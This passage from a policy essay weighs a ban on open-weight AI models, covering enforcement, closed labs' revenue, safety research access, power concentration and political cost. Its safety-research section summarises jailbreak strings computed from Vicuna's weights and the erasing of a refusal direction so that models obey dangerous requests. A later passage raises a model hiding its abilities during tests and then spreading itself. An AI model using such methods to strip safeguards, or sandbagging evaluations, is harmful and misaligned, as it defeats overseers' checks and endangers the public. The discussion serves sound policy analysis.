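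Foreign hosts are a larger gap, and MacCarthy himself considers offshore facilities and users the real enforcement problem. The government could partly close this gap by extending the November chip rule, which already makes some foreign data centres seek American permission for how they use American chips. It could add a condition that they not host banned models. But data centres would then need to know what their customers are running, as well as who they are, which the present rule already requires. The condition would also not apply to centres that use Chinese chips.

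### Businesses and private copies

Ordinary companies would probably obey a use ban. Their customers, insurers and auditors ask questions, an employee might report them, and a somewhat better or cheaper model is seldom worth a criminal charge. Pressure short of a ban has already led Anysphere to consider giving up Chinese models. MacCarthy predicts that outlawing dangerous models would drive them underground and make them as unattractive to ordinary users as stolen credit cards. This likely compliance is the best practical argument for a use ban, because the ban could end most use without catching every violator.

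Some companies would break the rule without knowing it, because they buy software from suppliers that don't say which model it contains. They could find out from the AI bill of materials that the House chairmen want, unless the supplier falsified it.

Almost no regulator could police private copies. Scher and colleagues propose to locate chips through purchase records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. These methods suit a data centre with thousands of chips, but seven H100s use only about five kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric kettles, and one person running them at home has no colleagues who might report it. There are also many copies. National Law Review reports more than a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, although many of these will be repeat downloads by automated systems.

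The journalist Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, objects that an American ban on open-weight models would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them." MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control make the same argument, and that governments have still improved public safety by banning guns. MacCarthy adds that governments also forbid copyright infringement and child pornography, knowing that some people will break the law.

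These comparisons support a ban on use if the harm grows with the number of users, but they are less helpful if one user can cause a catastrophe. Preventing 95 per cent of gun crime achieves a great deal. Keeping a model that could help someone start a pandemic from 95 per cent of its users may achieve very little, because the remaining 5 per cent probably includes the people who want to start one.

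Incomplete enforcement does more to prevent loss of control, where the danger can come from people who mean no harm. Suppose again that 10,000 people run a dangerous model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control of it in a given year, which makes the overall chance about 63 per cent. If a ban persuades 95 per cent of them to stop, 500 remain, and the chance falls to:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

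But people who ignore the ban may be less careful than those who obey it. If each of the 500 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 39 per cent. They would also have a reason to hide an accident, since reporting it would mean admitting a crime.

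## Whether a ban would increase the risk

Some opponents believe that a ban on open-weight models would make a catastrophe from superintelligence more likely. They say a ban could enrich closed laboratories, hold back safety research, concentrate power, push development abroad or out of sight, or use up political support that other safety measures need.

The strength of each objection depends on whom the restrictions cover. One country could ban the publication of open weights on its own, all the major countries could ban it while closed labs kept training, or governments could agree on a global halt for both open and closed developers.

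### More money for the closed laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are probably closer to superintelligence than any open-weight developer. Open-weight models take some customers from these companies and hold down their prices. If a ban removed that competition, the companies could earn more, spend more on training and reach superintelligence sooner, which would leave less time to learn how to align it.

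Some evidence suggests that open and closed models compete. Björkegren cites a study of one online marketplace, where their market shares rose and fell with their relative prices and abilities. He also found hints that the stocks of American technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around releases of open models, but the data are too noisy to rely on.

Krikorian gives two figures that allow a rough estimate of the money involved. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4 per cent of the revenue. For the same amount of work, closed models therefore cost:

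(96 ÷ ⅔) ÷ (4 ÷ ⅓) = 144 ÷ 12 = 12 times as much

If every user of open models switched to closed ones and spent the same as before, closed developers' revenue would rise by about 4 per cent. If these users instead bought the same amount of work at closed models' prices, revenue would rise by 50 per cent. Few people would pay twelve times as much for the same work, so the actual rise would probably be closer to the lower figure. But closed developers might raise their prices once a ban had removed the cheap alternatives.

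Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he says open-weight models might slow AI progress by reducing the largest companies' revenue, but he calls the idea speculative.

Open releases can also speed up the race. Other developers can study a published model's design and sometimes infer how its maker trained it. Greenblatt therefore opposes releases that reveal important new methods, although he thinks most AI companies leak so much that this seldom matters. Publication also lets more people work on making AI more capable. A laboratory whose rival is only a few months behind has a reason to spend more to stay ahead. Nobody has measured whether these effects outweigh the loss of revenue.

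### Models that outside researchers can inspect

Researchers often need to examine a model's internals to find out why it behaves as it does, and most people outside the large laboratories can do that only when the weights are published. A ban might therefore slow alignment research while developers of closed models continued to make them more capable.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) compares what researchers can do with closed and open-weight models. Researchers using a closed model can see its answers and sometimes the probabilities behind them. If the weights are published, they can also see the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text, and use them to answer many questions about how the model works. To study how training produced a behaviour, they may also need the training data or copies of the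 model saved during training.

Several well-known results depended on this access. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, to calculate strings of characters that would make it obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked, to varying degrees, on the closed chatbots ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models depended on a single direction, or pattern, in their activations. When they erased it, the models stopped refusing dangerous requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This finding helps researchers understand safeguards, but it also lets other people remove them cheaply.

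Researchers can learn some things about a model without its weights. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code, and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. But to study what such training changes inside a model, outside researchers used small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Some defenders of open weights expect a larger benefit over time. They argue that if thousands of people routinely look inside models, today's crude tools for doing so could become as standard as debuggers are in programming. People who use only closed models learn to adjust their requests until something works, without finding out why.

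### Whether older models or supervised access would do

A release ban would not take away the models researchers already have, and most safety research does not use the largest ones. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay looked for work using the weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and found very little. Researchers were using models with 8 or 32 billion parameters, which many proposed bans would not cover. Greenblatt replied that some also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and that he expected them to move to somewhat larger ones.

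Older models will become less useful to researchers as the frontier advances. If a future system hides its intentions from the people testing it, researchers can't learn how it does this by studying a model that isn't capable of such deception. Under a permanent release ban, outsiders would never get the weights of a system that capable.

Laboratories could instead let outsiders examine closed models under supervision. thezvi relays researcher Neil Chowdhury's suggestion that outsiders could get "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internals, without putting the weights online, but accepts that the weights might still leak. Greenblatt says better access for safety researchers would make open weights substantially less valuable.

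If closed developers gave independent researchers access to their models, those researchers could still do much of the work that a ban on open weights would prevent. But a company that chooses who examines its models can turn away critics or forbid experiments that might embarrass it. A ban would be easier to defend if the same law required closed developers to provide this access.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the cost in lives

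Greenblatt guesses that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19. He still thinks the benefits would probably be larger, because safety research outside the companies and greater public awareness of AI would make a takeover less likely.

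The required benefit is small if a takeover would kill everyone. To offset a year of those deaths, publication would have to lower the probability of human extinction by only:

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000125, or one in 80,000

Nobody could detect such a small change, and it could easily be in the opposite direction. If publication instead raised the probability of extinction by one in 80,000, it would double the expected deaths. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could increase the risk by helping people outside the companies advance AI. One commenter suggests a more direct danger, that a model could hide its abilities during its developer's tests and then spread by itself once published.

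Greenblatt does not advocate releasing these models, and he would consider doing so a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial third party had decided on it. He also expects publishing weights to do more harm than good once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. A superintelligent model would be well past both limits, so his argument does not support publishing one.

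### Power in a few hands

Even a superintelligent system that did exactly what its owners wanted could be catastrophic if only a few people owned it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that safety rules could concentrate control in this way. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never help someone do harm, so a government determined to prevent misuse has to keep the full model away from the public. Most people then use a restricted service, while the developer's staff can use the model without limits and build better ones with it. Others try to steal the model or get jobs at the companies and agencies that control it. Howard fears that groups who gain access this way could become more powerful than any state.

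People worried about AI safety also take the risk of concentrated power seriously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that publishing some models could allow acute misuse, but that keeping others closed could concentrate a great deal of power. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that open weights could decide whether people end up as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He thinks people could stay free without open weights, but that the ways to do so would be fewer and harder.

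Rules milder than a ban could also favour large companies. Amodei prefers chip controls, mandatory safety tests and action against distillation over a ban. Hindustan Times argues that all three help whoever already owns the computing power.

But publishing the weights would not spread power evenly. A company with a million chips could run thousands of copies of a superintelligent model for every copy a small business could afford. Howard's claim that controls on AI are hopeless also weakens his argument. In 2023 he estimated that training a powerful model would cost about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could pay, and he suggested that gamers could pool their graphics cards to train one. If so many people could train frontier models, a release ban would not limit them to a few owners. Training has since become more expensive, so concentration is more likely,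 but control is also more practical.

thezvi argues that publication could lead to more government control. Once dangerous models were circulating freely, governments would have to choose between losing control and watching closely what everyone did with AI. People would have remained freer, in thezvi's view, if the developer had kept the weights private. That is persuasive only if the models are dangerous enough for governments to react in this way.

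### MIRI's reply on authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues face a similar objection, since their treaty would put most AI chips in monitored facilities and track researchers. They admit that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more likely to end in authoritarian rule. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system were aligned, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They argue that a halt would prevent this and allow time to set up better institutions. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and openness about how governments use those powers.

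MIRI's reply defends a global halt but not a ban on releasing open-weight models. If closed laboratories kept training under such a ban, a handful of people could still end up in control, with fewer competitors to restrain them. MIRI's reasoning therefore supports Howard's objection to banning only open models.

A halt would still concentrate some power, because the United States and China could decide for decades who may train an AI system. Someone who expects a company to build superintelligence soon may reasonably prefer a halt anyway, but if they think superintelligence is far off, they would be accepting these new powers to guard against a danger that may never arise.

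### Development abroad or out of sight

A ban might also push AI development or use into places regulators cannot easily see. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues this in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Most countries can't train frontier models, and published weights are one of the few ways they can run advanced AI independently. Gomes expects that if governments restricted those weights without offering an alternative, people would turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules.

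His evidence comes from other restrictions:

- By December 2025, American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.
- In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employers had prohibited.

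The smuggling was large enough to matter for training. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figure for H100s, $160 million buys roughly 5,000 chips. Together they could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in:

10²⁵ ÷ (5,000 × 10¹⁵) = 2 million seconds, or just over three weeks

But the smugglers were getting around limits on chips. A developer that is allowed to train a model but not to publish it has no comparable reason to hide its training. The Gartner survey concerned public AI tools, many of which use closed models. It shows that employees ignore workplace rules, but not that a ban on publishing weights would lead developers to work in secret. Gomes himself thinks that governments could keep track of more users by subsidising access to monitored cloud services.

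Hedlin argues that if the United States abandoned open weights, Chinese models would spread further and safety would suffer. He would rather have American developers publish models with stronger safeguards and share the methods with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

There is better evidence for this than the nuclear analogy. As the Manhattan Institute says, irregular American releases have already pushed developers towards Chinese models, and a formal ban would probably push more of them to switch.

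The institute also reports that Chinese models are far easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than American ones. This is a problem for businesses that run Chinese models unaltered, but a determined attacker could remove the safeguards from either country's models.

It is less clear that any of this would bring a superintelligence catastrophe closer. An American ban on releasing model weights would not make OpenAI, Anthropic or Google move their training abroad. A unilateral ban on training would be more likely to shift frontier development to another country. Scher and colleagues think that even an agreement between the United States and China would gain only a couple of years unless the two countries could enforce it in other countries.

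Hedlin also argues that if America and China both published frontier models, they could make comparable promises about safety. If America published none, its proposals might look like an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. He may be right, but America could also cite the restrictions on its own companies as evidence of good faith.

China's own policy could make the argument that a ban would send users to foreign models less important. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in July to "encourage open-source" but warned about AI's advance in the same speech. The article suggests that China, too, may now need limits. If Beijing adopted them, users would have fewer strong foreign models to turn to after an American ban.

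### The political cost

Alexander objects to campaigning for a ban. He thinks supporters of open weights are powerful and completely convinced that they are right. If people who fear superintelligence fought these supporters now, he writes, they would use up all their "political capital and goodwill and still fail". They would then have less influence when they needed support for measures against an AI takeover, which he thinks cannot wait until after a small disaster.

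The two open letters of July 2026, both covered in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, give some support to this because people could support both. OpenAI signed the one on open weights, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the other, an employees' petition on pacing AI, "very important", according to a journalist's account quoted by thezvi. If the employees had also asked for a ban on open weights, he could not have supported both letters.

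Some people with friends in both camps believe this kind of damage has already happened. They think safety advocates' early attacks on open source helped turn accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, from an online subculture into an organised political force. The evidence is mostly personal impressions, and companies with money at stake would probably have fought AI regulation anyway.

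Safety advocates may also face a political backlash even if they don't ask for a ban. In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports. thezvi recounts that the first analysis he saw concluded that the bill would not end open source, but still condemned it because a regulator could later move the thresholds. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large providers to be able to shut down models they host. It would not cover published weights, but thezvi expects defenders of open models to worry that a later version might. If opponents see a hidden ban in every safety bill, advocates won't win many of them over by avoiding the subject of a ban.

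Greenblatt agrees with Alexander that the fight would have serious drawbacks. He also rejects opposing fairly harmless releases now to set a precedent for dangerous ones later, because advocates would be starting a large fight over something they only half believed in. He thinks large companies and governments are somewhat unlikely to want to keep publishing models once the models are capable enough for publication to be clearly harmful.

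One commenter replied that some people should still call such releases a terrible idea in advance, so that others will trust them after something goes wrong. Alexander's position allows for this, since he wants safety advocates to state their predictions honestly but not campaign on them. He also thinks they can support good policies that happen to restrict open weights, as long as they admit the side effect.

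His argument assumes that a campaign for a ban would fail. That was reasonable in August 2026, when the White House had just exempted open models even from voluntary testing, but a serious attack could quickly change that. The argument also gives no reason to oppose a ban that others have already secured. If Congress passed one because of rivalry with China, safety advocates would have used little of their influence on it.

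### Which bans the objections count against

| Objection | One country bans open release | All major countries ban open release, but closed training continues | Global halt to frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| It enriches closed laboratories | Weak, because foreign open models still compete | Strong | Does not apply, because laboratories can't spend the money on training more powerful models |
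| It holds back safety research | Moderate, because researchers can use foreign models | Strong, unless laboratories have to admit outsiders | Weak, because existing models remain available and do not fall far behind |
| It concentrates power | Moderate | Strong | Moderate, because governments gain power over chips and researchers |
| It moves development abroad or out of sight | Strong for open models, weak for frontier training | Weak, apart from secret releases | Moderate, because a secret project could overtake everyone else |
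| It uses up political support | Strong | Strong | Weak, because no lesser measure would do the same job |

The last entry reflects Alexander's view that safety advocates should save their influence for measures that have no substitute. Someone who considers mandatory testing sufficient would rate the political objection to a halt as strong.

Some objections to a unilateral American ban weaken others. If users moved to Chinese models, closed laboratories would gain little revenue and outside researchers would still have strong models to inspect. The objections that a ban would enrich closed laboratories and hinder outside research would be much stronger if nothing replaced the American models, but in that case users would not have moved to foreign ones.
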